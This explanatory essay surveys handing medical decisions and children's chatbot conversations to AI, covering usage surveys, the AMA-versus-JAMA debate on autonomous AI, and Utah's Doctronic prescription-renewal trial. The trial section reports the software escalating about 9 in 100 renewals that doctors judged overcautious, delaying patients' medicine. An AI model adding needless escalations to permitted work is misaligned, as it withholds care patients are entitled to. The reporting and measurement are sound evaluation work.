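# Handing medical decisions and conversations with children to algorithms

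## Which decisions and conversations are being handed to algorithms

An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn information into a result. In medicine, the result may be an estimate of a patient's risk, a suggested diagnosis, a draft letter or a prescription. Children use algorithms in tutoring software, talking toys and chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. A companion chatbot is one built or used for an ongoing, human-like relationship.

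People disagree about how much authority software's output should have in medical decisions and conversations with children, and about who, if anyone, should review it before it reaches the patient or child. Few people in the debate want to keep software out of clinics and childhood altogether. Most of the research and law on these matters, and most of the figures below, come from the United States.

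### Four degrees of delegation

The lightest form of delegation is advice to a professional. Software that advises a clinician about a particular patient is called clinical decision support. For example, hospital software might compare a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results and warn a nurse that a dangerous infection may be starting. The nurse examines the patient and a doctor chooses the treatment, so the warning has no effect unless somebody acts on it.

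Software can also advise a patient or a child directly. A woman who gets her blood results on her phone before her doctor calls may paste them into a chatbot and ask what they mean. A twelve-year-old may ask the same chatbot whether a rash is serious. The software doesn't formally decide anything, since both can ignore its answer, but no professional sees that answer before they act. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026) cites an August 2026 survey of 1,250 insured adults in which 15% had followed medical advice from AI without first consulting a doctor.

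Some software goes beyond giving advice and produces the decision itself, which a person must then approve. Many American clinics now handle patients' messages this way. The software drafts a reply, which may tell the patient to come in or stay at home, and a clinician reads, corrects and sends it. A doctor who receives advice treats it as one piece of evidence in forming a judgement, whereas a doctor who approves a draft starts from a finished text and looks for faults in it. This checking is called human review, a term that also covers checks made after a decision has taken effect.

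The most fully delegated decisions are made by autonomous AI, meaning a system whose output takes effect without a person approving that case first. The standard early example is IDx-DR, an eye test that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2018. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cost people with diabetes their sight. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the back of each eye, and the software returns one of two results: see an eye specialist, or repeat the test in twelve months. No eye doctor has to read the photographs first. The test covered only one disease, in adults already known to have diabetes, and a positive result led to a human specialist. Utah is now moving in stages towards a similar arrangement for some prescriptions.

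Patients seem to care much more about whether a doctor is involved in their treatment than about whether the doctor or the software goes first. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports a West Health-Gallup Center survey of 5,330 US adults. In it, 52% were comfortable with a doctor reading their scans with some help from AI, and 53% were comfortable with AI reading the scans if a doctor could override it. Only 13% were comfortable with no doctor involved. For decisions about medication, the figures were 45%, 49% and 11%. The survey did not distinguish between a doctor who checks every case and one who can override the AI's decision but may never look at it.

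### Risk scores and language models

Two quite different kinds of software do most of this work. A risk score takes a fixed list of facts about a person and returns one number. In a common design, each fact has a weight, which researchers estimated from the records of past patients:

total = w₀ + w₁ × age + w₂ × blood pressure + w₃ × smoking + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The second line converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1. A patient with a total of −2 has an estimated risk of about 12%. Newer scores use more complicated formulas, some of them very hard to interpret, but the output is still a number estimating one specific risk. Researchers can check it by following a thousand people who scored 12% and seeing whether about 120 of them fall ill.

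A large language model, the basis of today's chatbots, is an AI system that produces answers in ordinary language. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text from a very large body of writing. Further training then makes it more likely to give replies that people or automated graders rate as helpful. To answer a question, the model computes how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It has no fixed list of inputs and no single question to answer, so the same system can explain a blood test, mark an essay and comfort a teenager. Rewording a question can change the reply.

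Chatbots write fluently because they have learned which words tend to follow which, so an answer can be fluent and wrong. A sentence giving the correct dose of a medicine and one giving ten times that dose may differ by a single zero, and both are good English. Training makes the correct version more likely, and many chatbots can now also look things up, so a great many of their answers are right. But how smoothly an answer reads is no evidence of whether it is right. Sometimes the system lacks the facts that any answer would need. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas describes being so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would survive. A chatbot can produce a reassuring reply without any information about how the test will go.

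### Three terms for error

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or detector catches. If 100 people with a disease take a test and it flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of people without the condition whom the detector flags. If the same test also flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, its false-alarm rate is only 10%, but half of the 180 people who test positive are well. The share of positive results that are false rises as the condition gets rarer. If only 10 people in the 1,000 had the disease, the test would catch 9 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only one in twelve flagged people would be ill. Designers can usually reduce false alarms by making the detector harder to trigger, but it then misses more true cases. The same arithmetic applies to software that tries to detect users who are in a mental-health crisis or under age.

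Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a doctor may hear crackling in a patient's chest and suspect pneumonia, but send the patient home because the software wrongly labels the X-ray clear. The software's error harms the patient only because the doctor set aside a sound observation. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a system's accuracy alone how safe the system will be when people work with it.

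### How many people use them

Doctors' use of AI has roughly doubled in three years. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February, found that 72% had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Doctors used AI mostly for reading and writing, with 39% using it to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% to draft replies to patients. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

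In the West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, a higher total than the medical association's. The two results are compatible because the survey counted even a single use, while the association asked what doctors had built into their practice. According to Thompson, 53% of primary care doctors had used AI to review patients' test results or images, which suggests that it has moved closer to clinical judgement than the association's 17% implies.

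Patients have taken up AI nearly as fast. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), published earlier in the year, found that 32% had done so in the past year. Most of those users wanted a quick answer, but roughly one in five gave the cost of seeing a doctor as a major reason, and about as many had no regular doctor. Without a chatbot, people in these last two groups may get no advice at all. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some people also use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to understand laboratory results, and that nearly all of these users find the information helpful. A survey of users cannot show whether that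 information is correct.

Many children use chatbots before they turn 13, the official minimum age for the most popular ones. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families on media and technology, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 for its 2026 census. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of the 9-year-olds surveyed, 55% of the 11-year-olds and 73% of the 13-year-olds had used a chatbot. Nearly half of teenagers and a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used one at least weekly.

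Surveys agree much less about how many young people confide in these systems. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots in the autumn of 2025 and 54% had used them for schoolwork, but only 12% had sought emotional support or advice from them. The JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17, and NPR reports that nearly two-thirds used AI both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. A year of growth may explain part of the gap, but the surveys' wording probably explains more. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts told NPR that she asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many, which fits JED's description but would hardly count as emotional support in Pew's.

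The widest international evidence comes from a study by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. These figures are medians across the countries, not percentages of one pooled group, as Pplware's Portuguese report on the study, *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, makes clear. Among daily users, 50% had an AI companion. Daily use ranged from 20% in the United States and Britain to 39% in Brazil, which is a reason not to generalize from American figures to the rest of the world. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that of the 15,925 interviews, only those in Kenya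 and South Africa came from nationally representative samples. In the other 14 countries, people answered online and Gallup did not select them at random, so the percentages there may lean towards young people who spend the most time on the internet.

### What medicine and childhood have in common

Patients and children often cannot check the answer they receive. In KFF's poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, while 80% were confident that they could when it came from a doctor. Regular users were more confident than others, but the poll did not test whether they could actually tell the difference. In a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 people aged 9 to 17, only about a third understood that AI cannot reliably distinguish true information from false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many kids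 turn to AI before adults for help with homework* (2026).

These matters are also private, which hides mistakes from the people who might catch them. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of doctors believed that most of their patients were using AI, while 8% said that most of their patients openly acknowledged it. Embarrassment is one cause. TechTarget cites figures from the booking service Zocdoc showing that 39% of patients feared their doctor would judge them for using AI. One in six of the young AI users in the Los Angeles Times report had seen a chatbot produce something inappropriate, and most of them did not tell a trusted adult.

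Any harm may be hard to undo. If a chatbot's reassurance leads a patient to ignore a tumour for six months, the tumour may be harder to treat by the time the mistake is discovered. Any harm to children is likely to develop more slowly and be harder to trace, and researchers still disagree about how much of it chatbots cause.

The two fields differ most in the professional duties and standards that apply when the software is used. A doctor holds a licence, which the authorities can withdraw, and owes each patient the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances. Courts apply that test in malpractice cases. This duty already exists when a hospital buys a new risk score, so the argument is about how the software fits into it. A child's chatbot usually comes with no licensed professional and no agreed standard for what a competent tutor or companion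 would do. A tutoring program that a teacher supervises in class is much closer to the medical arrangement than a companion app on a phone in a bedroom.

Adults lose the same protection when they take a symptom to a chatbot instead of a clinic. TechTarget cites a KFF finding that 42% of people who use AI for health information do not follow up with a professional. About half of the 9- to 17-year-olds in Common Sense Media's survey had also used AI to ask about their health or body, and nearly half had never discussed AI safety with a parent or teacher.

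## Two opposing views on whether a doctor must decide

The main American doctors' organisations want doctors to keep authority over medical decisions, with AI in a supporting role. But in August 2026, the American Medical Association's journal, JAMA, published an essay by four authors predicting that software working alone will give better care in much of medicine, and that doctors who correct it will make the care worse.

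### Why doctors' organisations want a physician in charge

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, accepted in a 2024 policy paper that AI could transform health care but said it should not replace physicians' decisions (Medical Xpress, *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it*, 2024).

The American Medical Association adopted more detailed policies in June 2026, describing AI as an assistive tool that should remain under physicians' oversight.

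Under those policies, AI should not make decisions autonomously. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that delegates also told the association to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous tools for diagnosis, prescribing and the management of care. The tools would have to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating doctor, and their safety data would have to be open to audit. The AMA also opposes letting AI replace a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to pay for treatment.

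In August the AMA and the non-profit Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the physician's role. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists five responsibilities that the framework assigns to doctors: keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement, shaping new models of care, making sure that technology is safe and fair, and preparing the next generation of doctors. The two organisations wrote that they did not aim "to preserve every task physicians perform today". They defended the doctor's authority over a decision more than the work of reaching it. In November the AMA added a licensing policy, announced under the title *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

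One reason for this position is that patients don't say everything that matters. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls concluding, as a medical student, that a woman with abdominal pain had irritable bowel syndrome. The supervising doctor asked her the same questions, then noticed that she was looking at the floor and asked what was worrying her. Her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. Chida, who now directs a training programme for doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital, argues that software analyses the information it receives, while a good physician decides what information to look for.

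The diagnosis in that story did not change, so a study that scored only diagnoses would have rated the student and the supervisor equally, although the woman left the second conversation much less frightened. But the student, who was also human, missed her fear. Chida accepts that AI could probably replace doctors who only ask questions and announce a plan, and blames health systems for leaving doctors too little time to do more.

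Lee Schwamm, a neurologist, says in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* that doctors learn to read signs that almost nobody writes down, so the signs never reach a system that depends on written data. Doctors also need context, because a drug that is right for a disease may be wrong for a patient who cannot afford it, takes another medicine that reacts with it, or would rather live with the symptoms than the side effects. The AMA expects a doctor to weigh these things together.

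John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, stresses trust more than any other reason. In an article on Utah's prescribing trial, which Henry quotes, he called trust the foundation of medicine. Patients' current preferences support him, since few adults in the West Health-Gallup survey were comfortable with having no doctor involved. But preferences can change as people get used to a technology, and trust in a doctor helps a patient only if the doctor deserves it.

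A doctor, unlike software, can also answer for a decision to the patient who wants it explained, to the courts and to the licensing authorities. *Beyond the Exam*, a paper on governing medical AI, bases its case on this difference. It proposes "redlines", areas of decision that must stay under human authority however capable the software is. This argument does not depend on how well the software performs, so better test results could not overturn it, as they could the claim that AI misses unspoken signs.

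However, accountability may not require a doctor to approve every case. A hospital or manufacturer could answer for a system's errors. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA itself wants vendors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. But a company cannot easily offer a particular person who knew the patient and chose the treatment.

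Illinois law requires a human to make the decisions in one branch of care, therapy. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It therefore restricts what companies may sell as therapy much more clearly than it restricts general-purpose chatbots that people confide in.

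The AMA's position is more flexible than its slogans suggest. In October 2026 it published guidance on agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", and notes that oversight may change as the evidence does. The AMA has also proposed billing codes for analyses that algorithms produce without a physician's involvement at the point of care, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. The codes would not authorize anyone to use a product, but they would let hospitals charge for work that no doctor did.

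### The argument that AI alone will do better

The JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* was written by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and cancer doctor at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs an online clinic. Emanuel had once dismissed Vinod Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. He reconsidered after Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, sent him a book manuscript. Wachter predicted that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and that AI on its own would be medicine's "economy class", whereas the essay ranks AI on its own highest.

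They begin with five tasks that require thought rather than manual skill: gathering information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They write that AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at all five. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a study of 377 difficult cases, in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first 60% of the time. The figure was 15.9% for the 20 internal medicine doctors who reviewed 302 of the cases. In a randomised trial of people with type 2 diabetes, those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

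The paper predicts that this lead will grow. Most of the studies did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and many used general-purpose systems not adapted to the medical task, so a newer model with suitable instructions should do better. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the paper also dismissed a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 83 studies and found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of those studies had used older versions of ChatGPT.

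Counting an old model's successes while discounting its failures can be reasonable if newer models keep the abilities of older ones, because they may no longer fail in the same ways. But this reasoning only covers weaknesses in the models, not flaws in the studies. If simulated patients are easier to diagnose than real ones, a study that uses them will overstate the ability of new and old models alike.

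Doctors may also lose their own skills by relying on AI. The essay cites evidence of this loss, known as deskilling, among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. In the survey behind the AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), 88% of physicians were concerned about losing skills. The AMA concludes that doctors need better training, whereas the essay concludes that doctors will become less able to supervise the software.

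Their most disputed claim is that a human who corrects a superior system makes its results worse. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, but worsened them when the AI was better. They attribute part of the loss to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and say this tendency is strongest among experts. Their precedent is chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone but had fallen behind them by 2017.

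A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a doctor reviews a system's diagnoses, repairs half of its errors and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. If the system gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, the doctor repairs 100 errors and introduces 8, so the final total is 892. If a better system gets 990 right, the same doctor repairs 5 errors and introduces about 10, and the total falls to 985. In general, review improves accuracy only if

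(1 − a) × r > a × s

where a is the share of cases that the system gets right, r is the share of its errors that the reviewer repairs, and s is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. When a is 99%, r must be more than 99 times as large as s. Emanuel made the same point in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

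The result depends heavily on how well doctors choose when to intervene. A doctor who overrules the system only when it proposes something plainly dangerous will overturn very few correct answers. The formula also gives all errors equal weight. A doctor who stops one fatal dose and replaces two good choices with slightly worse ones has lowered the system's accuracy but probably helped the patients.

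The paper does not apply its claim to all of medicine. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and accepts that current robots cannot perform surgery or deliver babies unaided. Within the five tasks, it predicts that superior autonomous AI "will likely be ready" for use in "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030. This forecast is about when the technology will be good enough, but Emanuel told Southwick that widespread use would also require decisions about regulation, liability and payment, none of which are in place.

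Two of the four authors could profit if the forecast comes true. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which treats patients online with the help of AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who finds the essay's main claim plausible, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. He may be right, but that would only mean such conflicts of interest are common. The AMA also has an interest, since it represents the doctors whose work autonomous AI would take over.

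### Replies from other doctors

Whyte's main objection is to the evidence. According to TecnoAndroid, he said that many of the studies were simulations and that not all of them support the paper's conclusion. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the forecast concerned the next four years. This is a fair reply to the objection that today's systems are not good enough, but it doesn't explain why success with simulated patients should carry over to real ones. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, made the same criticism and called the claim unproven.

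Emanuel concedes that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical settings, and says the lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment is holding back such research. Clinics have good reason to wait for real-world results before letting AI act alone, but researchers cannot get those results until some clinics let AI do so.

Whyte also questions whether the five tasks amount to medicine. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte said that performing a diagnostic test is not practising medicine, which Whyte called an art. If so, a system could beat doctors at every task in the essay and still not give patients everything a doctor does. The weakness of this reply is that Whyte does not name anything measurable that would be missing.

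Sumant Ranji, a doctor who wrote about the essay for the University of California, San Francisco, is more specific. His *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws on the history of quality improvement, the effort to make hospitals better by measuring what they do. Reformers distinguished processes, such as ordering a recommended test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered. They spent decades measuring processes because these were easier to count, and found that improving them often did not improve patients' health. Ranji thinks research on AI could repeat the mistake, because taking a history, choosing a test and following a guideline are all processes. In a recent trial in Kenyan clinics, for example, AI improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of treatments that failed.

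The Kenyan software advised clinicians, so its disappointing result does not show what AI would have achieved alone. Emanuel's group could cite the result as another case of a human failing to use good advice. But it also shows that better diagnoses on paper can leave patients no healthier, which is enough to support Ranji's argument.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Wachter agrees with more of the essay than most critics do. Wachter shares its view that AI will often beat doctors when given a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. Wachter also expects AI to learn to assemble those facts from a messy case. They disagree about everything else that doctors do. Wachter compares doctors to the doormen of expensive apartment buildings, whom automatic doors should have made redundant. The doormen stayed because they also accepted parcels, fed pets and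 listened to complaints. A doctor likewise breaks bad news and helps a patient choose between treatments.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anybody, whereas American doctors make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. That leaves much room for improvement, but the figure doesn't show how many of those errors AI would avoid. They also cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which AI questioned patients in an online chat and made better treatment recommendations than doctors who could see its advice. Because the patients were real, the study partly answers Whyte, but it doesn't answer Ranji, since better recommendations don't necessarily make patients healthier.

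Prasad responds more directly to the argument from human contact. Prasad writes that even in cancer care, long conversations about dying take up a small part of a specialist's week, and that someone else can offer comfort. A kind local nurse who visits at home, together with AI that chooses the treatment, might serve a patient better than a trip to a cold clinic. But the two jobs can be hard to separate, as Chida's story suggests. The woman's doctor found out what frightened her during an ordinary medical interview, before anybody knew that she needed comforting.

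### When the alternative is no doctor

Comparisons between AI and doctors assume that the patient can get a doctor. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) that for most Americans the choice is "between AI and nothing". Zikry, who also works for Counsel Health, a company that provides care with AI, describes patients who run out of an essential medicine and cannot get a refill, and others whose urinary infections reach the kidneys because they were not treated promptly. Only 1% of people with heart failure receive the full recommended combination of drugs, and more than half die within five years. The federal government has asked companies to propose AI that would manage the condition independently.

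This argument requires much less of the software than Emanuel's does, because the AI only has to be better than what the patient would otherwise get, not better than a doctor. It also shows that requiring a doctor to approve every decision limits the supply of care to what the available doctors have time to approve.

Zikry probably overstates how many people face such a stark choice. Most users in KFF's polling wanted a quick answer, and only a minority gave cost as a major reason for using AI. AI is also not always better than nothing, since a chatbot's reassurance may keep a person with no doctor from going to an emergency room. Some of Zikry's examples have a simpler remedy. Birth control pills and cold sore treatments are available without a prescription in many countries, so lawmakers could remove the requirement instead of automating prescriptions.

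A diagnosis is also of limited use to a patient who can't get treatment. Researchers at Dartmouth are developing a chat application, Vox Cura, for remote areas without doctors. It questions the patient and suggests a likely diagnosis, but it cannot prescribe, according to Dartmouth Health's *How Will Doctors Use AI in the Future?*. A patient with an infection would still have to find somebody who can prescribe the medicine.

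Rajiva Gupta, a physician in Gurgaon, near Delhi, fears that poor people will be permanently left with AI and no doctor. In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, published in the Hindustan Times, he supports using AI to explain health information in local languages and to extend basic care where specialists are scarce, but writes that India must avoid AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. His objection is strongest if AI-only care is worse than care involving a doctor, as Wachter's "economy class" implies. If Emanuel's group is right that involving a doctor makes care less accurate, richer patients would be paying extra for less accurate care.

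Supporters of wider access do not necessarily want less oversight. Zikry would require independent evidence that a system is safe before its release, tests by people trying to make it fail, and a national minimum standard. Gupta favours expanding AI's role in stages and mentions UpDoc, a system that the Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025. A clinician sets a diabetic patient's targets and limits in advance, and the software then tells the patient how much insulin to take without the clinician approving each dose. Such a system might meet the AMA's demand that AI work at the direction of the treating physician, while giving the software much of the independence that Emanuel's group wants.

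### The facts in dispute

People who believe that a human being must answer for every medical decision may hold to that whatever researchers find. Much of the rest of the disagreement turns on questions that research could answer:

- Does AI keep its lead over doctors when real patients describe their own symptoms, leave things out and misunderstand questions?
- When AI does better at diagnosis or at following guidelines, do patients live longer or feel better?
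- Can doctors tell a system's errors from its correct answers, and do they lose that ability as they come to rely on it?
- How often do unspoken signs and knowledge of a patient's life change the treatment, and could a nurse or the software itself pick them up?
- What would the people who now turn to AI have done without it?

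## Utah's attempt to grant prescribing powers in stages

Some people would let software make medical decisions without a doctor, but only if the task is narrow, doctors have first checked its work on real patients, and a regulator can withdraw permission. This view lies between those of the doctors' organisations and the JAMA essay. Eric Bressman, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, has called for something like a licence for AI, with common standards that a system must meet before it practises.

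The main test of this idea is in Utah, which in January 2026 announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The plan is for doctors to check every renewal at first and eventually only a small sample. In October 2026 they were still checking every one, so the trial had not yet reached the reduced checking that people disagree about.

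### How Utah waives its own rules

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's commerce department in 2024. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the government waives some rules for a limited, monitored trial. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign any waiver. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a trial lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice by the same period or end it at any time for any reason.

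A company that wants to join now submits a short proposal and then a longer one, typically 20 to 50 pages. Outside clinical and technical experts review the longer proposal, and the office tries out the product. After the launch, the company sends data every month. *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office's guide for applicants, calls for quarterly public reports that compare how often doctors disagree with the AI with how often they disagree with each other.

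Utah can waive only its own rules, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What Doctronic's software may renew

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its contract with the state is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, but all the parties signed it in October 2025. In it, the state promises not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice when the software authorises a prescription renewal. The state also agrees not to penalise reliance on the software by disciplining the doctor named on the prescription, who in the later phases may never have looked at the case.

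The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already written it. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of medications it could renew had 192 entries, including vitamins, contraceptives, antidepressants, blood thinners, and drugs for asthma, diabetes and high blood pressure. The list left out injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

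To renew a prescription, the patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service, and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name matches. It then searches Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If those records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

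The software then asks the patient what condition the drug treats, whether the drug is working, and whether the patient has noticed side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and the blood tests the treatment requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal, which reaches the pharmacy with a notice that it came from an AI system. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

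If the answers conflict, fall outside the guidelines or suggest the drug is causing harm, the software passes the case to a doctor, which the agreement calls escalation. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors.

### The three phases of review

Under the signed agreement, a doctor licensed in Utah checks every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends the prescription straight away and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month.

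Some published accounts of these phases conflict with the signed agreement. Becker's, citing Politico, reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, once patients have received 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that doctors check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to review every case.

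The new rule is much stricter. Under the old rule, if 250 patients each renewed one drug, doctors would have seen an average of only 1.3 renewals for each drug on the list. Many uneventful renewals for allergy pills could have helped to release blood thinners from advance review. If the office uses the agreement's nine drug classes as its groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves the first phase.

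The Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal in October 2026. The first 12 months of the agreement ended that month, and the agreement could continue only if the office extended it.

### Results from the first five months

The state published its first set of results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software escalated the other 28%. Doctors thought that 69% of these escalations were appropriate and that 31% were overcautious. For every 100 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

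| Software's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

The doctor and the software therefore agreed on about 85 requests in 100. The six renewals that the doctor held back matter most for safety, because in a later phase they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. The doctor wanted further information, such as a laboratory result, and might then have approved them, so they were not necessarily dangerous. The nine overcautious escalations took up some of the doctors' time and may have delayed patients' medicine. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

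A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and usually agreed with the software. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. In about two of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed the prescription but both doctors wanted to know more. The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because the second doctor saw only disputed renewals, and so could reverse the first doctor's disagreements with the software but not the agreements.

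Doctors disagree with each other, so some disagreement with the software is normal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed among themselves. This comparison is fairer than requiring 100% agreement, but it measures doctors' opinions of the renewals, not what happened to the patients.

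The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. They also judged each case on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a patient's recent fainting spells, the reviewer would not know about them and might well agree with the renewal. A stronger test would have a doctor interview some of the same patients separately.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring, but doctors had authorised every renewal, so it is little evidence of how safe the software would be without them. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users. The office did not yet have strong evidence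 that the service benefited patients.

Doctronic had cited a much higher figure when it applied. In a company study of 500 online urgent-care visits, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, while its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Treatment plans can match more often than diagnoses because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. For example, a patient with a cold and one with mild flu may both be advised to rest and drink fluids.

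The study found 99.2% agreement between the software and doctors on urgent-care cases, not renewals. An urgent-care doctor usually has to work out what is causing a new complaint. A renewal depends on whether a drug that the patient has taken for months or years is still safe and useful, which may require a blood test or knowledge of another illness. Because the 99.2% and 91% figures measure different tasks, the fall doesn't mean that the software got worse. The 91% figure is more relevant to judging the Utah trial.

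### How much a few hundred cases can show

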